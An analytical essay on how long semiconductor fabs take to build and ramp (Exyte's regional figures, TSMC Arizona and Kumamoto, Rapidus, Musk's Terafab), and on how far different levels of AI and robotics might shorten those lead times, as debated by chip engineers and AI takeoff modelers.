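People still build, equip and start up every fab, and some do it twice as fast as others. In the best-known comparison, from Exyte, a fab takes 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. Tom's Hardware breaks the figures down by region.

| Region | Months of permits and design before construction | Months of construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
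| United States | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Europe | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 19 |

The totals run only until the fab can start processing wafers, according to Semiconductor Digest, so they leave out the production ramp. They are also somewhat optimistic, because each uses the low end of the range for permits and design, which is 14 to 20 months in the United States and 6 to 13 in Taiwan. The only Taiwanese project that Semiconductor Digest describes is a very large fab that took about 20 months. Exyte's Herbert Blaschitz would not name the American company that owned it, but it was probably Micron, which makes memory, so TSMC's logic fabs may take more or less time.

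Fab projects take 19 months longer in the United States than in Taiwan, with 8 of those months coming before construction starts and 11 during it. An American project with Taiwan's permit times would take 30 months, and one with Taiwan's construction times would take 27. Robots that worked through the night could therefore save up to 11 months, but they wouldn't shorten permitting.

Night work matters because only so many people fit on a site at once. Blaschitz's large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. If each worker puts in 200 hours a month, finishing in 13 months takes about 12,000 to 15,000 workers, while finishing in 24 months takes 6,000 to 8,000. Splitting the larger workforce into two or three shifts lets it use the same cranes and corridors without overcrowding.

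Blaschitz attributes much of the difference to experience. Taiwanese drawings leave out half the details found in Western ones, because the crews build fabs every day and already know them. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* also attributes slow American projects partly to a less experienced workforce and complex regulation. Blaschitz's remedy is "virtual commissioning", in which engineers start up a digital model of the fab and find its faults before anyone builds the real one. AI that did only office work could help a lot with this. It could draw every missing detail for an inexperienced crew, though the crew would still have to do the physical work.

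### From groundbreaking to volume production

The dates that chipmakers have announced for individual fabs show where the time goes after construction starts.

| Fab | Construction began | Months until tools could go in | Months from then to first wafers | Months from first wafers to start of volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | April 2021 | 20 | 16 | 6–8 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | December 2022 | 28 or fewer | 27–29 to volume production (planned) | – |
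| TSMC Kumamoto, first fab | April 2022 | 22 or fewer | about 10 to volume production | – |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido | September 2023 | 15 | 6 | 28–33 (planned) |

TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production, and four and a half from its announcement in May 2020. Installing the equipment caused the most trouble. In July 2023 TSMC said it could not find enough skilled workers to install chipmaking equipment, postponed production from 2024 to 2025, and sent technicians from Taiwan to help. It still started volume production at the end of 2024. TechSpot argues that TSMC's inexperience in the United States was only part of the problem, because fab construction is generally less efficient there. Modelers can take some encouragement from the 16 months between the July 2023 announcement and volume production, since guiding workers through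 unfamiliar installation jobs is one of the first things they expect AI to do.

The second Arizona fab is slower for a different reason. TSMC described the building as complete in April 2025, more than two years before it plans to start volume production, and the building stood empty for well over a year before the tools went in. TSMC had no technical need to wait that long, so it probably based the schedule on when it expected customers to want the chips and when it could get the tools. The full four and a half years is therefore an overestimate of the time needed to build a fab.

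TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, looks much better. Crews worked around the clock, and volume production began 32 months after construction started. But the fab uses 12- to 28-nanometer processes, which need no EUV tools and which TSMC had run for years. The second Kumamoto fab will be a fairer comparison because TSMC now plans to use a 3-nanometer process there, with volume production in 2028, according to *TSMC to Elon Musk* (Nenni, 2026).

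TSMC's fastest well-documented project for a leading-edge process is its first 5-nanometer fab, in Tainan, Taiwan. TSMC broke ground in January 2018 and began volume production in the first half of 2020, a little over two years later. The process was new, but its developers were also in Taiwan and could be on site within hours.

Rapidus is the most informative case, because it had never run a fab. It had its first EUV tool 15 months after breaking ground and began processing its first wafers six months later. That was far quicker than TSMC in Arizona, though Rapidus was equipping only a pilot line. If Rapidus keeps to its plan, it will need another 28 to 33 months to reach mass production, which is longer than it spent on the building and the first tools. Apparently, a newcomer with enough money and government support can put up a building and install machines as fast as an expert can, but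 getting a new process to work takes longer.

### Terafab

Musk's Terafab is a more extreme version of the same experiment. He announced its launch in Texas in March 2026 (Carlson and Grush, *Musk says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI chip project to kick off in Texas*, 2026). According to ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026), SpaceX and Tesla expect to need more than a terawatt of computing power, which exceeds the world's current supply. They plan to make, package and test chips under one roof, in a factory with 100 million square feet of manufacturing space.

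Culpium's *TSMC to Musk* (2026) puts the planned output at 100,000 wafers a month at first and eventually a million, a level that TSMC took 37 years to reach. The companies have reportedly told toolmakers to expect the million by 2032, with 700,000 wafers for memory and 300,000 for logic, and have told ASML that they might want up to 100 EUV tools by 2030. Both reports come from 吴's *曝马斯克 Terafab 晶圆厂拟向阿斯麦下达 400 亿美元订单* (2026), a Chinese summary of stories in Nikkei and The Information.

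These goals are inconsistent. By Dylan Patel's figures for Nvidia's Rubin chips, a million wafers a month in those proportions would supply about 50 gigawatts of AI chips a year, a twentieth of a terawatt. Making them would also take about 190 EUV tools. Even 100 tools would be about a fifth of what ASML would make from 2027 to 2030 if its output grew by 30 percent a year. The $16.8 billion set aside for the first phase is less than the $20 billion or more that Blaschitz gives as the cost of a single large fab. Tom's Hardware puts a typical phase of a leading-edge logic fab at about 20,000 wafers a month, so the logic wafers alone would require 15 such phases. The first phase is the only part with a schedule definite enough to compare with other fabs.

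Musk also thinks the industry builds its fabs the wrong way. Lin (2026), in *From TSMC’s Gigafab Ecosystem to the Tesla Terafab Vision*, quotes him as saying that "they are getting clean rooms wrong in these modern fabs". He offered to bet that Tesla would have a 2-nanometer fab where he could eat a cheeseburger and smoke a cigar.

The idea behind this is sensible, because wafers in a modern fab travel in sealed pods, and robots take them out only inside the machines' own clean enclosures. The air around the wafer therefore matters more than the air around the people, and a fab might be able to relax the standard for the room if it sealed everything else better. But technicians have to open the machines to service them, which lets in air from the room. The building also has to damp vibration and supply gases with impurities of no more than a few parts per billion, and better-sealed machines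 wouldn't change either requirement. If Musk is right, he could save much of the time spent bringing a cleanroom up to standard, which is 9 to 12 months in one rough industry timeline, but the ramp would take as long as before.

Asked about Terafab on TSMC's earnings call in April 2026, Wei gave his "no shortcuts" rule and also said that "the fundamental rules of the foundry game have never changed", Culpium reports. Asked again at the shareholders' meeting in June, he wished the project "good luck" and said it would take "quite long" to come about, according to Nikkei Asia's *TSMC “not afraid of competition” as CEO wishes Elon Musk good luck*.

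Musk replied to the April remark by saying that SpaceX and Tesla would remain major customers of TSMC, according to Mujtaba in *Elon Musk Tells TSMC’s CEO That Terafab Wouldn’t Exist if the Foundry*. He said they would not need Terafab if TSMC could make the "staggeringly" large number of chips they wanted. He was defending the reason for the project and did not say why Wei's three to five years would be wrong. Even a severe chip shortage does not make a fab quicker to build. Both men also have something to gain from the argument. Culpium points out that Musk might be trying to frighten TSMC into expanding faster, while Wei might hope that Musk will lose his nerve.

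As a less ambitious solution, Samsung offered Tesla more capacity at the fab it was already building in Taylor, Texas, according to a Bloomberg report that TrendForce's *TSMC on Terafab* (2026) summarises.

The target dates have changed several times. In April, the same Bloomberg report said Musk was aiming for the first chips around 2029, and Mujtaba described a trial run that year of 3,000 wafers a month. By August, according to the technology analyst Jon Peddie, the plan was to make small batches in a research fab near Austin by early 2027 and the first chips at the main site, in Grimes County, by late 2027. In October, Musk told investors that he hoped for volume production in the third quarter of 2028. Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026) quotes him putting "big error bars" on that date and calling the schedule "very aggressive".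 Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* gives the target as the third or fourth quarter.

The research fab is already behind the August plan. Tesla broke ground on it in April 2026, and SemiAnalysis expects the building to take 15 months and the equipment another six. The fab would then process its first wafers around January 2028, a year later than planned. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV tool from ASML* adds that the first EUV tool should arrive in the middle of 2027 and may sit idle until the building is ready. At least for this first small fab, then, the EUV tool, the scarcest machine in the industry, apparently won't cause the delay. Reuters' *ASML financial guidance includes Terafab plans, CFO says* reports that ASML's expansion plans for 2027 and 2028 take Terafab into account.

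Local television reported in early December 2026 that SpaceX had broken ground at the main Terafab site and filed construction permits (Graves 2026, *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance*). The report came about four months after the governor of Texas welcomed the project and less than nine months after Musk launched it. Exyte allows 14 to 20 months for permits and design in the United States, so permits have delayed Terafab less than they usually would, even though nearly 900 county residents had signed a petition about it by August.

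If construction in Grimes County now goes as fast as in Taiwan, the fab could start processing wafers in January 2028. That would leave 6 to 11 months to reach volume production by Musk's target, and TSMC's first Arizona fab took 6 to 8 months. So the target is possible if SpaceX, which has never run a fab, builds at Taiwan's speed in Texas and then starts production about as quickly as TSMC did. It would also have to do this without having learned much from the research fab, which would be starting up at the same time.

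SpaceX also has no mature process to copy, unlike TSMC in Arizona. Terafab plans to license 14A, Intel's next process, which Musk described to investors as "not yet totally complete", according to Tom's Hardware. If construction takes as long as it has for other American fabs, and the step from there to volume production takes the 28 to 33 months Rapidus plans, volume production would begin in 2031. That seems a more realistic guess than 2028. The companies are preparing for a delay, and 吴 reports that Tesla may have Intel make its next chips if Terafab falls behind.

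Terafab could still get help from TSMC, the company it was meant to replace. *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026), a Hungarian news item from HardverFokusz.hu, reports that TSMC has discussed helping to build and maintain Terafab in return for some of the fab's capacity, without licensing its own technology. If TSMC's engineers started up the fab and it opened on time, that would be weak evidence that a newcomer could do the same without their help.

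### Why a data centre can open in eight months

Musk's confidence may come from his experience with data centres. Nvidia said in 2024 that his company xAI had built a 100,000-processor supercomputer in Memphis in 122 days. xAI used an existing factory, so that figure is not comparable with the time it takes to build a fab on an empty site. But Nvidia also said that training started 19 days after the first rack of processors arrived. TSMC took about 16 months, some 25 times as long, to get from its first tools in Arizona to its first wafers.

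A data centre is full of identical racks, which arrive tested and need power, cooling and a network connection. The tools in Blaschitz's fab need about 100,000 connections, which carry dozens of different gases, chemicals and kinds of waste. Many of the tools have only a few others like them, so a crew that has just finished one may have learned little that helps with the next.

Racks also work largely independently. If 1 rack in 100 fails, the data centre loses about 1 percent of its computing power, and the owner can open the first hall while crews are still building the second. A fab, however, cannot finish any wafers if it lacks 1 of the 100 kinds of machine that a process needs.

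The biggest difference between data centres and fabs is that data centres have no ramp. Operators spend days or weeks finding faulty cables and processors, and they can see within minutes whether a repair worked. A new fab makes mostly bad chips at first, and its engineers wait weeks or months to see the full effect of a change. The slow learning behind a data centre has already happened in the fabs that made its chips.

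The speed of data centre construction is therefore a fair guide only to the first part of a fab project, the building and its utilities. If TSMC's builders had got the first Arizona fab ready for tools in 8 months instead of 20, with everything else unchanged, volume production would have begun after about 31 months instead of 43. That would be much faster, but installation and trial production would still have taken nearly two years.

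Fabs could become somewhat more like data centres if a company built the same fab many times over. Suppliers could then deliver larger parts already connected and tested, and crews would have done every job before. This is another reason the modelers' case is strongest for a process that stays the same.

### How much money and urgency can do

A project that matched the fastest time achieved for each stage would take 31 months, much less than usual. That includes 6 months for permits and 13 for construction, as in Taiwan, and one year for the ramp, the low end of Wei's range. To double capacity every year with that lead time, the industry would need about five times as much capacity under construction as in operation, compared with seven times for a lead time of three years. Every other country could in principle reduce its lead times to Taiwan's level without any AI, though the United States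 would need to change its laws and put thousands more construction workers on each site.

Strong demand is already speeding up some parts of the chip supply chain. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that ASML is cutting the time to build and test an EUV tool from 22 weeks to 15 or 16. TSMC has been closing old production lines to make room for leading-edge ones, which Culpium calls the fastest option TSMC has, although it notes that the old lines are very profitable because TSMC has already paid for them. TSMC shipped 28 percent more wafers in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, its fastest growth in six years, but some of the increase may have come from using existing lines more fully.

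Nobody has built a leading-edge fab as if cost did not matter, but a rough calculation shows how far companies might go if they did. A fab making 20,000 wafers a month could supply the logic chips for about 4 gigawatts of Patel's AI data centres a year. Those data centres would cost around $200 billion to build. If the chips were the only thing missing, each month's delay to the fab would hold up about $16 billion worth of data centres. Even a tenth of that, $1.6 billion, would be a quarter or more of the cost of the fab building. It would then make sense to run three shifts, buy spare tools for the ramp and put up buildings before ordering the machines for them. Chipmakers do some of this now, but they also have to consider whether they will want the fab in ten years.

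Past projects are a poor guide to how much time each of these measures would save. Only a few recent ones can be compared, and they differ in country, process, company and demand. Kumamoto had both night shifts and an easy process, so nobody can tell from its 32 months how much time the night shifts saved. The fabs in the table also had human engineers and, at most, the AI tools of the early 2020s. An AI that could direct thousands of inexperienced installers, or learn twice as much from each trial wafer, would change the stages that took longest in Arizona and at Rapidus, but no past project had one.

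Terafab will be more useful as evidence if it succeeds than if it fails. Volume production in 2028 on an unfinished process would contradict Wei's rule, even with human engineers doing most of the work. A long delay would show that a well-funded newcomer trying to move fast could not make up for TSMC's experience in the late 2020s, a conclusion most modelers would not dispute.

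## Which disagreements are factual and which come from assumed capability

Chip engineers and takeoff modelers are often describing different AI, so Terafab could open on time or years late without settling their argument. Coleman, the Samsung engineer, imagines AI that does office work at ten times human speed, while Shulman imagines AI that runs whole industries better than any human manager could. Applying such assumptions to the same fab project shows how much of the disagreement comes from them.

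### One fab, three kinds of AI

Suppose a fab takes four years today, the middle of Wei's range. Permits and design take 8 months, the building 15, and installing and qualifying the first complete set of tools 9. The ramp then takes four learning cycles of four months each, so the lead time is

8 + 15 + 9 + (4 × 4) = 48 months.

The table shows how these terms change with AI that does all office work ten times faster, with the same AI plus capable robots, and with AI far beyond human experts that can redesign tools and processes. The figures are illustrations that fit the evidence on buildings, tools and yield, but nobody has measured the values in the AI columns.

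| | Today | Fast office work | Office work and robots | Redesigned tools and processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits and design (months) | 8 | 5–6 | 5–6 | 1–6 |
| Building (months) | 15 | 12–14 | 6–10 | 3–6 |
| Installing and qualifying tools (months) | 9 | 6–8 | 4–6 | 1–4 |
| Learning cycles | 4 | 2–4 | 2–4 | 2–3 |
| Months per cycle | 4 | 3.5–4 | 3–4 | 0.5–2 |
| Lead time (months) | 48 | 30–44 | 21–38 | 6–22 |
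| Doubling time of capacity (years) | 5.3 | 3.3–4.8 | 2.3–4.2 | 0.7–2.4 |

The last row assumes that leading-edge capacity grows 14 percent a year today, as in Coleman's baseline, and that the ratio of capacity under construction to capacity in operation stays the same.

Fast office work saves 4 to 18 months. AI could finish the drawings in days, but officials would still have to review them and crews would still have to put up the building. The column also includes AI guiding technicians through installation, which needs no robots. Capacity would then grow by 15 to 23 percent a year, a range that includes Coleman's 17 to 18 percent. Coleman's guess is therefore reasonable for the AI Coleman describes, provided companies keep building as cautiously as they do now.

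Robots would save the most time on constructing the building. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* suggests that robot crews working around the clock could build a factory in three to six months. The table lists six to ten months for a fab, which is harder to build. The site would then be ready for tools 11 to 16 months after the project began, but an EUV tool ordered on the first day might not have arrived by then. The building might stand empty for a while unless robots also sped up the toolmakers. Robots would save less time during the ramp, because machines already handle the wafers. The slightly shorter cycles depend on the fab being able to afford spare tools, which keep queues short.

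If AI can redesign the process, every term could shrink. The shortest cycle in that column is Rapidus's 15-day target for urgent wafers. A six-month project would also need officials to approve it almost immediately. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* assumes that advanced AI removes regulatory delays entirely, but that depends on governments as well as AI. The column also excludes the time needed to invent the new process and build the first tools for it. Companies might copy such a fab quickly, but the first one could take years longer.

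The ramp accounts for more than half of the gap between the best and worst totals for human-level AI, with or without robots. The number of learning cycles AI can save therefore matters more than construction speed.

### What evidence could settle

Coleman and Binder both expect AI to shorten the ramp but not eliminate it. A chipmaker could measure how many learning cycles AI saves by starting up two fabs that copy the same process, with AI choosing the experiments in only one. But Coleman says much of the information needed for a better forecast belongs to companies with strong commercial reasons to keep it secret.

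Outsiders can see much more of how fast toolmakers expand. In ASML's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Christophe Fouquet says the company expects to ship about 65 EUV tools in 2026, over 50 percent more than in 2025. In April, ASML (2026) had expected at least 60. Part of the jump may come from capacity that sat unused in 2025, and planned growth slows to 30 percent in 2027. Still, the supply chain is not at a fixed physical limit if it can grow by half in a year with human engineers.

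ASML is also shortening its tests. Finance chief Roger Dassen said the company sees "opportunities to reduce the testing protocol and still maintain quality", according to The Next Web, though Coleman argues that nobody can speed up assembly and testing at will. Part of the time it takes to make an EUV tool is apparently due to caution, but this doesn't come close to showing that ASML could make one ten times faster.

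Higher prices could soon provide more evidence of how fast suppliers can grow, because the extra money could fund the guarantees that would test this. ASML has finished talks with its main customers about charging more for the value its tools provide, and expects the full effect from 2028. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) adds that construction of a second large campus in Eindhoven began in September.

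Even the number of tools the world needs is uncertain. ASML says its current model can expose 230 wafers an hour, three times the 75 that the analyst Dylan Patel assumes, and that a model due in 2027 will manage 260. At 230 wafers an hour, making a gigawatt's worth of AI chips in a year would take about 1.1 tools, compared with Patel's 3.4. But toolmakers usually quote speeds for favourable conditions, and many real layers need longer exposures. Fabs could narrow that range immediately by publishing their real throughput.

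Measuring how much fab know-how has been recorded is harder. In Asterisk, Lee suspects that machines already do most of the routine work in fabs, and that people remain mainly to fix things when they break. If so, AI most needs to learn about rare events, which have few recorded examples. An AI could diagnose 99 percent of faults correctly and still leave a fab idle because of the other 1 percent. Its results on unfamiliar faults would therefore be more informative than a high average score.

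Robot reliability raises a similar problem. Lee recalls that ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 percent of cases correctly, but people found it very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 percent, which means a hundred times fewer errors. He also worries about wear, such as a motor in a robot's elbow that grinds down within a week. A software update can reduce errors but can't replace a worn motor. Samsung's trials of maintenance robots in 2027 could measure both error rates and wear, if they run long enough and Samsung publishes the results.

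### What each side assumes about AI

Data from today's fabs can't show whether far more capable AI would find another way to make chips. Cotra can imagine superintelligent AI directing lab research that produces tiny, partly biological, self-copying machines, and she thinks it is hard to justify giving this a very low probability. Lee agrees that enough smart AI would probably find a way, but says it might take decades. He points out that aircraft are in some respects more sophisticated than birds, yet engineers are nowhere close to building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch.

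Binder notes that AI has begun producing original proofs of long-standing open problems in mathematics. These successes don't settle the question either, because a computer can check a formal proof quickly, while a new way of making chips needs new machines and months of trial wafers before anyone knows whether it works. Modelers who rely on such an invention should estimate how many physical trials it would take, and engineers who rule it out should say whether their objection would still hold for an AI that learned ten times as much from each trial.

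Both sides also make assumptions about robots, although companies could test some of these now. Coleman treats humanoids as a separate breakthrough that might not follow soon after AGI. Binder thinks robots mainly lack competent control, and points to amputees who have farmed and welded with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman said that robot hands are expensive because companies make so few of them, partly because they lack software that could use the hands well. Cotra also thinks software limits robots more than hardware does, but Lee thinks the hardware needs a lot of work too.

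A chipmaker could test whether a robot's body or its AI is the limit by having an experienced technician service a real etching machine through a remote-controlled robot. If the technician succeeded, the robot's body would be good enough for that job, and better AI might be all it lacked. If several experts failed, better AI probably wouldn't be enough without better robot hands.

### Different questions in the same words

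Chip capacity could double every year even if fabs still take years to build, provided companies build enough of them at once. With the fast office work in the table, they would need 5 to 12 times as much capacity under construction as in operation. With robots, they would need 2 to 8 times as much. Disputes about lead time are therefore often about whether anyone could equip so many sites at once.

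The starting point also matters. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder stresses that yearly doubling applies to an economy that already has the best equipment for growing. The reader who had asked about leading-edge chips replied that these chips might not become the bottleneck until the fourth doubling. The economy would by then be at least eight times its original size, so chips could stop later growth even if they hadn't slowed it at first.

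Binder and Coleman predict similar growth for the first few years. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double once AGI arrives, and at the growth rate Coleman estimates, leading-edge chip capacity would double in 4.1 to 4.5 years. Binder then expects electricity to double again in two years, while chip capacity growing at Coleman's rate would take more than four. But Coleman's estimate covers only the next two or three years, not the later period when the two differ most.

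People also mean different things by "today's technology". *Part 1* uses average American methods from 2017. For 97 industries whose products have changed little enough to compare, *Part 3* also considers the cheapest method from any of five years going back to 1947. A commenter on *Part 3* imagined making everything five times smaller, because most industrial processes run faster at smaller sizes, and calculated a doubling time of about five weeks. Neither change would help much with a leading-edge fab. Nobody made leading-edge chips in 1947, and in *Part 3* the computers that replace workers always come from the 2017 economy.

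### Whose views actually conflict

Part of the gap between Shulman's and Coleman's numbers comes from the AI capability they assume. In Shulman's scenario, the robot industry doubles in months only after AI has made most of the possible improvements to its own software. By then, he told the Dwarkesh Podcast, there could be enough computing power for tens or hundreds of millions of human-scale minds, which would manage human workers, convert the car industry and design new fabs. He acknowledged that he was skipping over "the most important months in human history". Coleman's AI does office work quickly and starts with the industry as it is now. Someone could consistently expect slow growth just after AGI and very fast growth under Shulman's assumptions.

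Binder's disagreement with the engineers is mostly factual, because Binder assumes human-level AI, without superintelligence or new technology. *Part 1* assumes that someone has already done the research needed to create robotic workers, but Coleman also considers AGI with capable humanoids, and the humanoids hardly change Coleman's estimate. Given similar AI and robots, Binder and Coleman disagree about whether robots could build fabs and tools much faster than people do, and whether heavy spending could make an industry with such long lead times several times larger. Toolmakers' output and the first building sites staffed by robots would provide evidence on both questions.

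### What would change Coleman's mind

Coleman lists five developments that would be reasons to expect AI to speed up chip manufacturing significantly. Four of them mention AGI, so they can't fully happen before AGI exists, and none of the five has clearly happened as of December 2026. Some would also be much stronger evidence than others.

One test is whether a simulation can accurately predict yield without any wafers. Coleman thinks this would require essentially perfect physics at the nanometre scale, and notes that nobody can fully simulate even waves on a beach. Such a simulation would prove the engineers wrong about the ramp, but its absence proves little, because a much rougher model could still save many trials. A fairer test would be whether simulation had halved the number of learning cycles.

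The most useful condition is that AGI helps ASML go from about 65 EUV tools a year to more than 200 within two years. Anyone can check the number, and reaching it would suggest, as Coleman says, that the limits on manufacturing are mainly organisational. ASML would have to raise its output by about 75 percent two years in a row. Its current plans lead to about 110 tools in 2028, which would do the work of only about 124 of today's tools even if they all ran at the speed of the 2027 model. If ASML repeated this year's 50 percent growth every year, it would pass 200 in 2029. A failure to reach 200 would be harder to interpret, since ASML might fall short because customers had not committed to buying that many.

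We would learn very little from faster concrete. Coleman would be impressed if AGI found a way for concrete to reach full strength in hours without weakening the structure. But road crews already use special cements that let roads carry traffic within hours, and fabs still take years to build. At most about four months of a four-year project depend on concrete.

A new way of printing fine patterns would matter far more if it needed no EUV tools and companies could scale it up quickly. It would remove the constraint that Patel expects to become the tightest and show that AI can redesign chipmaking, which is an assumption in the fastest scenarios. For now, the industry is investing in more EUV. The next EUV machine, High NA EUV, gathers light from a wider angle to print finer patterns. Intel has begun using it in volume production for some processors, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches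 new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Samsung plans to follow in 2028 and TSMC around 2030.

Fouquet says the High NA programme began more than ten years ago, which shows how long human engineers take to bring even an improved version of an existing tool into production. If AI helped bring a new type of machine into production in two or three years, that would be strong evidence for the modelers' view, even if the machine printed only a few layers of each chip.

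Coleman's remaining condition, which doesn't depend on AGI, is that automation has eliminated the need for repeated physical trials in some other complex industry, such as aerospace or pharmaceuticals. Researchers could look for examples now, but elimination is too strict a test. Aircraft designers simulate much of what they once tested in wind tunnels, and they still fly prototypes. Measuring how much development times fell when simulation replaced some of the tests would be more useful. A fall of half would make a much shorter ramp more plausible, while little or no fall would support the engineers' doubts.

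### What Cotra and Lee would watch

Cotra and Lee were discussing AI that could survive without people, so the signs they named in Asterisk relate less directly to fabs. Cotra asks whether robots lack good hands because of cost, meaning somebody could build a great one for $100 million, or because engineers don't know how. She would also like to see graphs of how robot hands are improving and how many humanoids factories are making. Better hands would help with installing and repairing tools, but they would hardly increase the number of learning cycles.

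She would also push back her forecast if general-purpose robotics stagnated, which it hasn't so far. Binder reported in August 2026 that robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. This supports the modelers on the range of jobs robots can learn, but it is weaker evidence about fabs, where a robot's mistakes cost far more than in folding laundry.

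Lee calls humanoid robots "a canary in the coal mine". He would shorten his forecast if their numbers rose rapidly, even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. Production is moving in that direction, doubling quickly from a tiny base, but this growth isn't yet evidence that robots are cheap, durable or easy to repair.

Lee would conclude that people were still essential if robots improved quickly but few of them were humanoid. Even if Lee is right that AI will need people for decades, fabs could still multiply quickly. Lee expects specialised robots to take over 95 to 99 percent of a job, with people doing the rest while companies scale up production. If that happened throughout the supply chain, the same workforce could produce 20 to 100 times as much, which is close to Binder's argument about the few tasks that robots cannot do.

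The supply-chain map that Cotra wants would show what people and machines do at TSMC, in power plants and everywhere else. She guesses that AI currently depends on tens of millions of people and wants to track how that number changes. The number would be a good measure of how close AI is to surviving without people, but not of how fast fabs could multiply, because a step can need very few people and still take months. The map would help estimate that speed only if it also showed how long each step takes and how soon each supplier could double its output.
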